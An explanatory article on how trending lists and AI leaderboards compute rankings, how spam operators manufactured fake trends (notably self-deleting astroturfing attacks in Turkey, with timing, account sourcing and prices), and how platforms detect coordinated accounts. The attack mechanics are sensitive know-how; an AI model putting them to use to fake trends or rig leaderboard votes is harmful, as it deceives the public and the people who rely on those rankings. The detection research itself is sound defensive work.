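# How platforms protect trending lists from spam campaigns, and what carries over to AI leaderboards

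## How do trending lists and AI leaderboards compute their rankings?

A trending list is a social platform's public list of topics whose activity is rising unusually fast. An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots. Each turns many small events (posts, votes, answers to test questions) into a short ordered list, and people act on the result. Readers click on trending topics. Consumers, investors and technology companies treat some AI leaderboards as a credible sign of a model's quality, as Hays, Li and colleagues note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026).

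A high rank gives people a reason to cheat. Spammers can post about a topic from hundreds of accounts to make it look popular. An AI developer can rig votes, enter many versions of one model, or train a model for the test. Platforms have fought spam campaigns for well over a decade, and whether their methods would help a leaderboard depends a good deal on what each ranking counts.

### Why a small burst can beat a large total

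Twitter, now X, wanted its Trends list to show what people were discussing more now than before. If the list ranked topics by volume alone, words such as "the" and "a" would top it every day, as Foster reported in *The Algorithmic Magic of Trendspotting* (2012), an account of a lecture by the Twitter researcher Kostas Tsioutsiouliklis. Even without those words, the list would mostly show what people always talk about. Twitter had to explain its approach in 2010, when users suspected it of censoring the hashtag #wikileaks, which was popular but missing from the list. The company denied blocking it and said that conversation about WikiLeaks was not growing fast enough relative to its level on an average day.

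So the platform has to compare current activity with expected activity, but the simplest methods are biased by topic size. Dividing current by expected activity overrates tiny topics. In Foster's example, a topic that jumps from its usual five mentions a day to 25 would outrank one that went from 5,000 to 7,000. Subtracting overrates very busy topics, which can gain hundreds of posts in an hour through ordinary fluctuation.

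A burst score is a measure of how far a topic's current activity exceeds its expected level. A simple one expresses the excess in units of ordinary fluctuation:

score = (observed − expected) / √expected

The square root comes from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for a count when many people each have a small chance of adding to it. A count that averages 100 typically differs from that average by about 10, the square root of 100. Foster's small topic scores about 9 and his large one about 28, so this method sensibly ranks the large topic higher.

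If a topic that normally draws 20,000 posts an hour rises to 22,000, the excess is 2,000 and the ordinary fluctuation is about 141, so it scores about 14. If another topic jumps from its usual 10 posts an hour to 400, the excess is only 390, but the ordinary fluctuation is about 3.2, so it scores about 123. The smaller topic ranks higher with less than 2% of the posts. It would have needed only 55 posts in the hour to match the larger topic's score of 14, while the larger topic would have needed more than 37,000 to reach 123.

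A topic that was quiet beforehand needs less activity to get a high score. This helps the list pick up an earthquake that a few hundred people have just felt, but it also makes trends easy to fake, because anyone can choose a quiet topic or invent one. Faking a trend is easier still on a list for a single city. Foster mentions a meme hashtag, #10PeopleImGladIMet, that was among the top trends in Greensboro, North Carolina, when Twitter's formula kept such memes off the national list.

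Twitter's methods have resembled this score. Tsioutsiouliklis described a chi-square test, which compares observed frequencies with expected ones, using the past month's tweets to set the expected frequencies. A subject whose share of tweets rose from an expected 30% to 50% had a squared difference of 400, while one that rose from 3% to 5% had a squared difference of only 4, although the proportional rise was the same. A textbook chi-square statistic also divides the squared difference by the expected value, and the burst score above is the square root of the result. Twitter's patent *Trend detection in a messaging platform*, which goes back to a 2015 application, begins with a Poisson model and flags counts far enough above the mean. Neither source establishes which method X uses today.

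Most of the practical difficulty lies in estimating how much activity to expect. Use of the hashtag #FF, for "Follow Friday", rises above its daily average every Friday, and use of "good morning" rises every morning. The method in the patent accounts for this by comparing activity from 5 to 8 p.m. on a Friday with the same hours on earlier Fridays. Tsioutsiouliklis said that Yahoo had managed to model such cycles for each topic, at great expense.

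Trend detectors also have to balance speed against accuracy. The patent describes three measures of a detector: precision (the share of flagged topics that are real trends), recall (the share of real trends that the detector flags) and the time it takes to notice a trend. Counting over shorter intervals finds trends sooner but raises more false alarms, because there is less evidence about each topic. Twitter told business customers in 2015 that no single algorithm was best, since the right balance depends on what the user needs.

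### From post to list on X

X's *Trends Recommendations*, an undated help page, describes the company's whole current system. Software first splits the text of posts into phrases, often the names of people, places or organisations. It then attaches facts about the author, including the account's age and the author's interests, country, region and city. A phrase with this context is a candidate trend. X lists no other inputs to detection, so this step does not appear to use links between accounts.

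A filter then removes stop words, curse words and posts from accounts that X does not consider credible, such as new accounts with few followers. The system counts what remains in real time over several time windows, so it can detect both a spike lasting minutes and a slower climb. It then uses "statistical algorithms" to turn these counts into a score for how trendy each candidate is, but X does not publish the formula.

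The system produces millions of trends every day. For each user, it retrieves those that match the user's location and interests, and drops any that it has marked unhealthy or the user has blocked. It then puts the rest in a rough order by adding the trend score to a measure of how similar the topic is to the user's interests, with similarity given 50% more weight. A moderate burst on a topic that closely matches the user's interests can therefore rank above a bigger burst on another topic.

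X uses two machine-learning models to set the final order of trends, both optimized for engagement, meaning clicks. It trains one continuously on user behavior and the other offline on a larger set of features. Clicks on the displayed trends become training data. If a manufactured trend is displayed, real people may click on it out of curiosity, and the models then learn from those clicks too. When someone reports a trend as irrelevant or spammy, X hides it from that person.

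X users can open a tab that ranks topics by location alone, without personalizing them, and in the European Union the Trends box beside the main timeline isn't personalized either. According to X's Trends FAQ, the number of posts is only one factor in the ranking, and X groups hashtags on the same topic, such as #MondayMotivation and #MotivationMonday.

### Leaderboards built on votes

An arena is a leaderboard based on votes by people who compare answers from two anonymous models. The best known belongs to Arena, a company formerly called LMArena. Its site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena under the research organisation LMSYS. On 22 November 2026, its main text leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

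*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a voting process in which a visitor writes a prompt and reads two answers side by side, from models that the platform has picked. The visitor then picks the better answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, and visitors may vote as often as they like.

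To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for comparisons in pairs. It gives each competitor a strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

Pr(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. Arena can't observe the strengths directly, so its software estimates them by finding the values that would make the recorded votes most probable (maximum likelihood), then ranks the models by those estimates. A model's estimated strength is its Bradley-Terry score.

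Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. Each result means odds of 1.5 to 1. The statistical model multiplies these odds, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared them directly. This is how a site can rank 427 models, which form about 91,000 pairs, with an average of only about a hundred votes per pair. For the same reason, a dishonest vote between A and B also slightly shifts the scores of models that weren't in that battle.

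Arena first used a different method, the Elo system from chess, which adjusts ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that Arena switched because most versions of an AI model stay fixed, while chess players improve and decline, so the order of the votes should not matter. The new method, which counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, also gave much steadier ratings.

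The chess-style numbers survived. To get them from the strengths in the formula above, one divides by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), multiplies by 400 and adds 1,000. Arena calls this rescaling purely cosmetic. On the resulting scale a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. The conversion from a win rate p is

gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

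Hays and colleagues observed in March 2026 that the first-ranked model on Arena won only 58% of votes against the twentieth, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points (400 × log₁₀(58/42)). In November 2026 the margins were similar. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points, the runner-up had 1,520, and the fifteenth model had 1,493. By the same formula, voters would prefer the leader to the runner-up 51% of the time and to the fifteenth model 55% of the time.

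Because the margins are so thin, many ranks depend on chance. Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst ranks consistent with the uncertainty in all the scores. This spread can be wide. In sample results from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its ranking code, Grok 4 ranked third with 1,093 points and a 95% interval from 1,078 to 1,108. Only one model's interval was entirely above Grok's, and six others overlapped it, so Grok could have ranked anywhere from second to eighth among the ten models shown.

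An arena score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores, because adding the same amount to every model's strength leaves every predicted vote unchanged. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Over 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. People had become harder to please but had not changed their minds about which model was better, which is some reason to trust the ranking more than any absolute verdict.

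Voters like longer and more heavily formatted answers, so Arena estimates how much such features sway votes and corrects the scores for them. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), this "style control" has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. The arena described in that paper uses the same correction.

### Leaderboards built on fixed tests

A fixed-test leaderboard ranks models by their score on a set list of questions or tasks. The usual score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. The organiser also has to decide details such as how to score invalid replies. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025) counts any reply that is not one of the four permitted options as wrong, so a model cannot gain by failing to answer.

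Accuracy looks like an exact measurement, and on those particular questions it nearly is. But the questions are a sample from all those that the organiser might have asked, and a different sample would have given a different score. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n questions, the typical error from sampling is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that gets 80% right on 2,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs roughly 1.8 points either way. The difference between two such models is noisier, and if their errors are independent, it has to reach about 2.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Models on a leaderboard answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question can often detect somewhat smaller gaps. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

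Organisers often don't report this uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating it, notes that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. It reanalysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined two newer versions of CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the computations behind scientific papers. On both versions, the five best agents were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy.

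A leaderboard percentage describes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, but most readers want to know how it would perform across the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy", according to a summary in the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The standard error above links the two only if the model had not seen the questions before. A model that has memorised the answers can have perfect benchmark accuracy and poor generalized accuracy, and no error bar will reveal it.

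### What the numbers stand for

A trending list is meant to measure spontaneous public attention, and anyone with an account can contribute to the activity it counts. An arena is meant to measure human preference. Volunteers supply the prompts and votes, though developers decide which models to submit. A fixed-test leaderboard is meant to measure ability on a kind of task. Its organiser writes or collects the questions, and the competitors' own models answer them. The public can therefore corrupt a trending list or an arena, but the competing developers have the best opportunity to cheat on a fixed test.

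In each case the published number stands in for something harder to observe, which exposes it to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop measuring well once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy broke down once authorities tried to steer by them. Similarly, a rise in posts is good evidence of public interest as long as nobody posts in order to produce the rise, and a high score on chemistry questions is good evidence of skill in chemistry until developers start training models to pass that exam. The law doesn't cover how much worse a measure gets, which depends largely on how easily someone can change the number without changing what it stands for. As the burst score showed, this can be very easy.

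One easy way to manipulate these rankings is a Sybil attack, in which one actor controls many accounts and poses as many people. The computer scientist John Douceur introduced the term in a 2002 paper, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. The attack works on trending lists and arenas because their statistics assume that people act independently. The Poisson distribution describes posts from many separate individuals, and the Bradley-Terry model treats each vote as independent of the others. If one person uses 39 accounts to post ten times each about the obscure topic in the earlier example, the score is 123, the same as if 390 strangers had each posted once. Telling the two cases apart requires information about who controls each account, which is hard to get. In the Arena records that Chen and colleagues studied, the closest thing to an identity for each voter was a code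 derived from the network address, which one person can change and a whole office can share. A fixed test doesn't depend on input from a crowd, so extra accounts help there only by allowing extra attempts.

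## How does a spam campaign manufacture a trend?

Astroturfing means faking grassroots support by making centrally run activity look like the work of independent people. The best-documented case on a trending list took place in Turkey, where attackers exploited the fact that Twitter counted posts towards a trend without later checking whether they still existed. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice from June 2015 to September 2019. Its figures are dated, since they describe Twitter years before it became X, but they show how attackers make a fake trend, from the first post to the sale.

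### An attack that erases itself

The attacker controls several hundred accounts and picks a slogan. At a chosen moment, each account posts the slogan once, with extra text to get past the spam filter. In Turkey this text was random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". A few minutes later the accounts delete their tweets. Twitter refreshed its list every five minutes, and the slogan usually appeared near the top at the next refresh. People who clicked on it found an almost empty page, which whoever hired the attacker could fill with their own posts.

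Elmas and colleagues define such an attack as a set of posts, all containing the target keyword, that meets five conditions. If p is the time at which an account publishes a post and d the time at which it deletes it, the conditions are:

1. Many posts: there are more than κ of them.
2. Posted together: latest p − earliest p < α₁.
3. Generated content: each post consists of the keyword plus ready-made or machine-generated text that passes the platform's spam filters.
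4. Deleted together: latest d − earliest d < α₂.
5. Deleted quickly: d − p < θ for every post.

The definition doesn't set specific thresholds, so it can apply to other platforms. In the Turkish attacks, both time windows were usually a few minutes long, and most tweets stayed up for less than ten minutes. The deletions distinguish this method from other kinds of astroturfing, which also need many posts, close timing and some kind of filler.

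A few hundred simultaneous posts give a brand-new slogan a very high burst score. The score would have collapsed within minutes if Twitter had recounted the surviving posts at every refresh, but it did not. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks some data, the data change, and the program acts on the old result. Elmas and colleagues thought Reddit was probably immune to the same trick because it ranks threads by the votes they have at the moment of ranking.

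Deleting the tweets also hides the attack. The owner of a hijacked account sees nothing unusual on their profile, other users have nothing to report as spam, and a researcher who collects tweets after the slogan trends finds only the reactions of real people. In September 2018, attackers pushed #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians get out") onto the trending list. The press covered it widely, and at least five academic studies attributed the hashtag to the Turkish public, according to a follow-up paper, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023).

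### How the researchers found deleted tweets

Researchers can't search for deleted tweets, and outsiders don't know in advance which slogan an attack will use. Elmas and colleagues therefore used the Internet Archive's copy of a public stream that contained a random 1% of all tweets and notices giving the exact time of each deletion. They matched the stream to a record of every trend in Turkey since July 2013.

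They also set up a decoy Twitter account and gave its login details to a "free followers" website that advertised through fake trends. Over six months, the attackers used the account to post and delete 563 tweets. This gave the team examples that certainly came from the attackers and confirmed that the nonsense tweets were automated.

Two of the researchers then labelled one random trend per day by hand, 2,010 in all, after reading the first ten tweets about each, including deleted ones. They counted a trend as attacked if those tweets followed an obviously automatic pattern and were quickly deleted. On 200 trends that both of them labelled, their agreement was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. They found 182 attacked trends, the earliest from June 2015. In a second round, on 4,255 trends from 2017 onwards, they found 838 more, or about one in five. They used these labels to build a simple classifier,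 which relies mainly on whether the sample contains four or more deleted nonsense tweets, and ran it on the whole record.

### How often it worked

The classifier found 19,485 different keywords, pushed by 108,682 accounts. To estimate how often attacks succeeded, the team searched for hashtags that showed the same pattern but did not reach the list that day or the next. They found 1,085, compared with 21,030 that did trend, and put the success rate at 94.8%. Some of the failures contained phone numbers, profanity or words related to pornography, which Twitter's filters probably caught. Others were the attackers' own mistakes, such as when one tried to promote "Tree Fest" but got "Tree" onto the list instead.

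Attacked keywords reached the list about five minutes after the typical tweet about them, as fast as the refresh cycle allowed, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends. Most attacked keywords entered in the top five, many at number one, and they stayed for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered in the top ten. The attacks fairly clearly caused the trends rather than just contributing to them. In 1,166 of the 1,650 cases with exact timings, the attackers had already deleted all their sampled tweets when the keyword appeared on the list.

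Between 18 June and 1 September 2019, fake trends made up on average 47.5% of the keywords that reached Turkey's top five on a given day, and 19.7% of those that reached the global top ten. That summer was unusual because Istanbul reran its mayoral election on 23 June, and the peak of 68.4% came four days before the vote. Across the top 50 since 2015, the share was only 6.6%, partly because attackers had little use for positions that users rarely scroll down to.

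Elmas and colleagues stress that the counts are lower bounds, because they had only 1% of tweets. An attack of 400 tweets would leave four in the sample on average, but by the Poisson distribution it would leave at least four only 57% of the time. An attack of 200 tweets would do so only 14% of the time. Attacks that small could succeed. Elmas describes how, in February 2023, 200 accounts posted a slogan within one minute accusing Elon Musk of ruining Twitter, and it reached first place in Turkey and eighth in the world.

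The 94.8% success rate is probably too high for attacks overall, because small attacks are the most likely to fail and the classifier is likely to miss them. It is best read as the success rate of attacks with several hundred tweets or more. The team also could not see personalized trends, and their method could find only attackers who used this trick. They found no clear case outside Turkey through 2019, but by 2023 Elmas was also observing such attacks in Brazil and the United States.

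### Who buys a trend, and whose accounts push it

Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Among 1,031 attacking accounts that were still active in March 2019, the researchers judged that 486 looked human, with original tweets and genuine conversations. Another 304 looked dormant, and 157 did nothing visible except retweet. Some of the human-looking accounts openly supported the opposition while their deleted tweets praised President Erdoğan, which strongly suggests that someone else had access to them. The researchers reached 13 of the owners. Some had no idea that attackers were using their accounts. Others felt helpless or didn't think stopping it was worth the trouble, since the attackers used the account for only a few minutes at a time.

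Attackers got into Twitter accounts with stolen passwords or through malicious phone apps, according to *Mass scale manipulation of Twitter Trends discovered*, a summary from EPFL, the Swiss university where the team worked. The phishing sites offered free followers or a chance to see who had looked at your profile, as shown in slides for a conference talk, *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attack* (Elmas, 2021). Fake trends led victims to these sites, so each successful attack could supply accounts for the next one.

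Twitter gave less weight to new accounts, so attackers seem to have kept older ones in reserve. Of the attack accounts still on the platform in 2023, 65% had joined their first attack more than a year after they were created, and only 14% within three months. When Twitter removed accounts in bulk, attackers began using other batches of old accounts almost immediately. They may also have faked locations to make a slogan seem to come from across the country. Among the accounts followed for a week in the 2021 study, 384 posted from at least two places and appeared to travel an average of 24,582 kilometres.

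The people who ran these accounts were mostly selling a service, and an ordinary Google search turned up agencies offering "trend topic" packages. The team sorted all 6,566 keywords that attackers had pushed onto the list in 2019 and found 2,131 illicit advertisements, of which 1,421 were for betting sites. Another 1,219 keywords were appeals to the government, such as requests for jobs for food engineers or pardons for prisoners, while 802 concerned party politics and 592 concerned religious cults. A Ponzi scheme called Çiftlik Bank bought a place on the list 29 times with cheerful slogans about new facilities, before its head fled in 2018 with 129 million dollars.

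To find out which operators worked for which clients, the researchers linked any two accounts that had taken part in the same attack. The accounts formed six clusters, which they took to be controlled by a handful of operators. The same cluster often promoted political rivals. One cluster had promoted 80 slogans for the governing party, the AKP, and 80 for the main opposition party, the CHP, which suggests that its operator was a contractor rather than a party's own propaganda unit.

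The client and contractor also divided the work, with the contractor getting the slogan onto the trending list and the client campaigning in public. About 147,000 accounts posted about the attacked trends and left their tweets up, but only 817 of them ever took part in an attack. Clients got very different results. Only bots posted about a slogan for a café in the city of Samsun, while the anti-Syrian hashtag became a national controversy. Elmas and colleagues could not measure how many people read or believed a fake trend.

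### Weibo, where the spammers had to keep going

Sina Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site, had a different list and a different kind of spam. Around 2011, it ranked 50 keywords by how often they had appeared in the past hour, so a high total mattered more than a sudden jump, and one burst of posts would not hold a place for long. In *Artificial Inflation*, Yu, Asur and Huberman (2012) followed this list for 30 days and collected 574,382 posts on 811 topics. Retweets made up 65% of the posts, compared with 35% in earlier work on Twitter trends, and they grew over time in an unusual pattern that original posts did not follow.

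Yu and colleagues were suspicious of Weibo accounts that existed only to repeat someone else's posts. When they looked up the 40 most prolific retweeters a month later, 37 had disappeared. Weibo users could not close their own accounts, so the researchers assumed the company had removed the missing ones, most likely for spamming. One account in the sample had retweeted a single user 134 times. Of the accounts that averaged 30 or more retweets per person they retweeted, 88% were gone, compared with at most 8% of those that averaged one or two.

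By this test, 4,985 accounts were suspect, 1.08% of the users in the sample, and 49% of all retweets were associated with them. Without those retweets, the growth curves had the same shape as on Twitter. The customers here were mainly businesses. Of the 4,665 users whose posts the suspect accounts had boosted, 79% were verified by Weibo, and a check of 50 of these found mostly commercial accounts, such as travel agencies, supermarkets, fashion brands and hospitals.

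The 49% includes other people's retweets of the suspect accounts' posts, and Weibo may have removed some of those accounts for reasons unrelated to spam. More importantly, the researchers began collecting posts on a topic only after it had appeared on the list. Their data therefore show heavy artificial activity around trending topics, which probably helped to keep them on the list, but not what put them there. The Turkish evidence on how topics reach the list is much stronger, since it covers the minutes before a keyword trended.

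### What has changed since

The trade in fake trends continued in Turkey after the first study. In his follow-up, Elmas identified over 212,000 accounts involved and estimated that the fake share of Turkey's daily top five averaged 21% in 2020 and 30% for most of 2021. It fell to 10% in March 2022, after a large purge of accounts, and was back at 20% by November. The attacks were continuing in early April 2023, about a month before Turkey's general election. The fake share at that time ranged from 9%, at weekends, to 35%, and Elmas saw attackers pushing more consequential political slogans than before.

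The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is more about fake engagement in general than about trending lists, and there is no count comparable to the Turkish one, partly because outsiders can now see less. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) examines the developer apps that operators used to run their accounts in 43 influence operations, which Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. X has since removed the data that identified the app behind a post.

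Fake engagement is still cheap. In late 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought more than 100,000 fake interactions, delivered by 30,011 accounts across seven platforms, for *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a report from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. They paid €121 for 17,442 comments on their own test advertisements. A ready-made X account cost about 1.3 euro cents. At that price, the 200 accounts behind the Musk slogan would cost €2.60, although accounts that cheap may well fail the credibility filter that X applies before it counts posts.

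The recent attack most similar to the Turkish one also exploits an action that users can undo. On X, anyone can repost something, cancel the repost and repost it again, which puts the same post back in followers' timelines. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.43 billion reposts from April 2025 to March 2026, in threads that X had classified as Japanese and that had drawn at least 1,000 reactions. As on Weibo, a small group was responsible for most of the activity. Of the accounts that repeated reposts, 2.4% (8,685 accounts) produced 88% of the cases in which an account reposted the same post more than once. The heaviest repetition came from groups of accounts that habitually did this and targeted the same posts, and 98% of it promoted text in Chinese characters, mostly commercial spam such as get-rich-quick offers and adult content.

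This repetition seems to have gained spammers few extra readers. Toya and colleagues compared posts boosted by accounts with similar reach and found that posts an account reposted many times had about as many readers as those it reposted once. They caution that spammers choose which posts to repeat, so the comparison cannot establish cause and effect. Over the year, the groups shifted from bursts lasting minutes towards a steady 24-hour cycle. A daily routine is unlikely to trigger a burst detector, so these spammers were probably targeting timelines rather than the Trends list.

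Having many accounts doesn't guarantee success either. In August 2026, X announced that it had uncovered a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). A Clemson University researcher then examined the accounts X had blamed for stirring up opposition to data centres. Most had received no engagement, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026).

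*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) documents clusters of political accounts that posted identical videos. One cluster had 68 accounts that used synthetic voices, and 21 of them still had automatically generated usernames. Another cluster promoted a candidate's web page in posts published within five minutes of each other. Some of these coordinated posts had no hashtags, so their purpose can hardly have been to make a hashtag trend.

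AI changes the filler text more than the rest of the method. In 2021 Elmas and colleagues thought attackers used random words, such as "lightning rod" and "milk frost", because sensible short posts about a brand-new slogan were too difficult and costly to generate. Any current language model can write thousands of such posts. An analysis by the security company Cyabra, included in the report by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, describes fake accounts that use AI-generated text and images to blend into ongoing conversations. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) analyses 1,140 AI-driven Twitter accounts that followed and amplified one another, and notes that each may look normal on its own.

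The review *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) cites findings by Microsoft's threat analysts that several operations tried AI-generated content and then went back to simple tricks that had worked before, such as putting a trusted logo on a false story. Good prose matters little when a trend lasts two hours and the posts are deleted before anyone reads them. It matters more to a campaign that leaves its posts up, because fluent and varied text removes the most obvious sign that one operator wrote them all. The operator still has to get a few hundred accounts to post about the same thing at nearly the same time.

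## How do platforms tell a coordinated campaign from a real surge?

A burst score does not show who controls the accounts behind it, so a platform needs other evidence to spot a campaign. It can judge each account on its own record, look for accounts that repeatedly act together, or measure how similar accounts are across many posts. Most published research on coordination uses Twitter data, according to a survey of 125 papers, *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024).

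### Judging accounts one at a time

Early detectors looked for automated accounts (bots) and judged each account separately. Researchers collected accounts they believed to be automated or human, recorded features such as account age, follower count and posting rate, and trained a model to classify new accounts as one or the other. The model outputs a bot score, which estimates how automated an account looks. X's credibility filter for Trends is a simpler version of the same idea.

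This method takes few resources and can work on an account's first post, before any pattern exists. But operators can buy or hijack accounts that pass the check, as they did in Turkey. Elmas and colleagues point out that the bot detector Botometer used a snapshot of a profile, so after the attackers deleted their tweets, it would have had only the owner's ordinary posts to analyze.

Automation is also a poor sign of deception. Some harmless accounts are openly automated, and human trolls type their own posts. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) checked the bot scores of three sets of accounts they had identified as coordinated. These accounts were more likely than others to have high scores, but in two of the three sets, most had low, human-like scores.

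Some suspicious behaviour only shows up when you compare accounts. For instance, anyone may change their username, but 23 accounts took the username @GullyMN49 within five days in March 2017. Pacheco and colleagues suspect that someone was trying to keep a notorious persona alive after complaints to Twitter.

### Accounts that keep turning up together

A real surge also brings many accounts to one topic at nearly the same moment, but it is much less likely to bring the same accounts back for later topics. Suppose a platform has a million users, and a random thousand of them post about each trend. Each trend then has about 500,000 pairs of users who both posted about it. The expected number of pairs who both posted about two given trends is only 0.5, and for three trends it is one in two million. Real users are less random than this, since fans of the same football club post about the same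 matches, so a detector has to require more than a couple of coincidences.

CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook deployed against fake likes, searches for groups of accounts acting in lockstep. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, define lockstep with four numbers. A set of accounts and a set of targets (pages, projects or hashtags) qualify if:

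1. there are at least n accounts and at least m targets;
2. every target received an action from at least a share ρ of n accounts in the set;
3. those actions on a given target all fell within a period of length Δt.

The period can be different for each target, and a ρ below 1 allows for an operator who uses only some of the accounts on each job. Suppose accounts a and b like page x in January, b and c like page y in March, and a and c like page z in June. If the rule requires at least two of the three accounts to like each page within a 30-day period, the group is in lockstep. No account liked all three pages, and no two accounts appeared together more than once, so comparing accounts in pairs would reveal much less.

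CopyCatch starts from a few seed targets, because checking every combination of accounts and targets would take far too long on a large site. For each seed, it adjusts the time window, finds the largest group of accounts and targets that fits, and repeats. It keeps the groups that exceed the minimum sizes. This is fast enough for a site with hundreds of millions of likes, but it may miss some groups.

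SynchroTrap, a method published in 2014, also relies on timing. It matches actions that fall within the same time window, then looks for clusters of accounts with matching actions. If a program divides the day into fixed five-minute slots, however, two posts a minute apart can land in different slots. Two posts d minutes apart share a slot with probability 1 − d/5, so fixed slots miss an average of 50% of pairs over all gaps from zero to five minutes. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (Magelinski, Ng and Carley, 2021) therefore uses a window that slides along with the posts, which recovers the missing pairs.

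Magelinski and colleagues also had an ethical reason for concentrating on synchronized posts. Police forces monitor social media for signs of protest, and a general detector of coordination could help them find the organisers. Grassroots organisers mostly rely on personal contact and would struggle to get hundreds of people to post within the same few minutes, which software can do easily. A detector that looks only for closely timed posts should therefore catch more automated networks and fewer protest movements.

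Lockstep tests can miss operators who buy new accounts for every job, since no pattern repeats, and patient operators who spread the work out. According to earlier research that He and colleagues review, some sellers of Facebook likes evaded detectors by imitating ordinary users and avoiding bursts.

### Building a coordination network

Pacheco and colleagues combined these ideas into a general method for building a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose behaviour is more alike than chance would explain. The analyst first guesses what a campaign would have to do, then chooses a trace that this would leave in the data. For example, if the campaign promotes its clients by retweeting them, the trace is the set of posts each account has retweeted.

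Imagine a sample of 10,000 accounts, including these five:

| Post | Accounts that retweeted it | Weight | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity news | 5,000 | 0.3 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Football result | 1,000 | 1 | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Cake recipe | 100 | 2 | | | | | ✓ |
| Casino advert 1 | 10 | 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Casino advert 2 | 10 | 3 | ✓ | ✓ | | | |

Half the sample retweeted the celebrity news, so it is no surprise that two accounts have it in common. Sharing an advert that only ten accounts retweeted is much stranger. The method therefore gives rare traces more weight:

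weight = log₁₀(accounts in the sample / accounts that retweeted the post)

The next step is to compute how similar each pair of accounts is. A common measure is cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones:

similarity = (sum of squared weights of shared posts) / √(sum for one account × sum for the other)

A and B share the two adverts, which contribute 9 each, or 18 in total. The squared weights of A's posts add up to 18.09 and those of B's posts to 19, so their similarity is 18/√(18.09 × 19), or 0.97. B and C score 0.72, and A and C score 0.67. The ordinary users D and E score 0.46, C and D score 0.33, and every other pair scores lower. Without the weights, A and B would score only 0.67 and D and E would score 0.82, so the method would pick out D and E because they both like football and celebrity news.

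The analyst then discards links below a cut-off and identifies the clusters, which are sets of accounts connected directly or through other accounts. A cut-off of 0.6 gives a single cluster of A, B and C. At 0.9, C drops out, which lowers recall. At 0.3, the links between C and D and between D and E remain, so all five accounts merge into one cluster, which lowers precision.

Pacheco and colleagues applied this method to several kinds of trace. For retweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, they left out accounts with fewer than ten retweets, because a few can match by chance, and kept the strongest 0.5% of links. For images from the Hong Kong protests, they kept the top 1% and found three clusters totalling 315 accounts, one posting pictures that supported the protests and two posting pictures that opposed them. Around the 2018 American midterm elections, they linked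 accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags in a day. They reasoned that paraphrasing software could vary a campaign's text, but the posts would probably keep the same hashtags.

On one October day, the largest of these hashtag clusters had 404 accounts. All had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted to President Trump on its users' behalf about gun deaths. The accounts were certainly coordinated, but it was impossible to tell from the network whether their owners were sincere. Share buttons on news sites cause a similar problem, because strangers who use them post identical messages.

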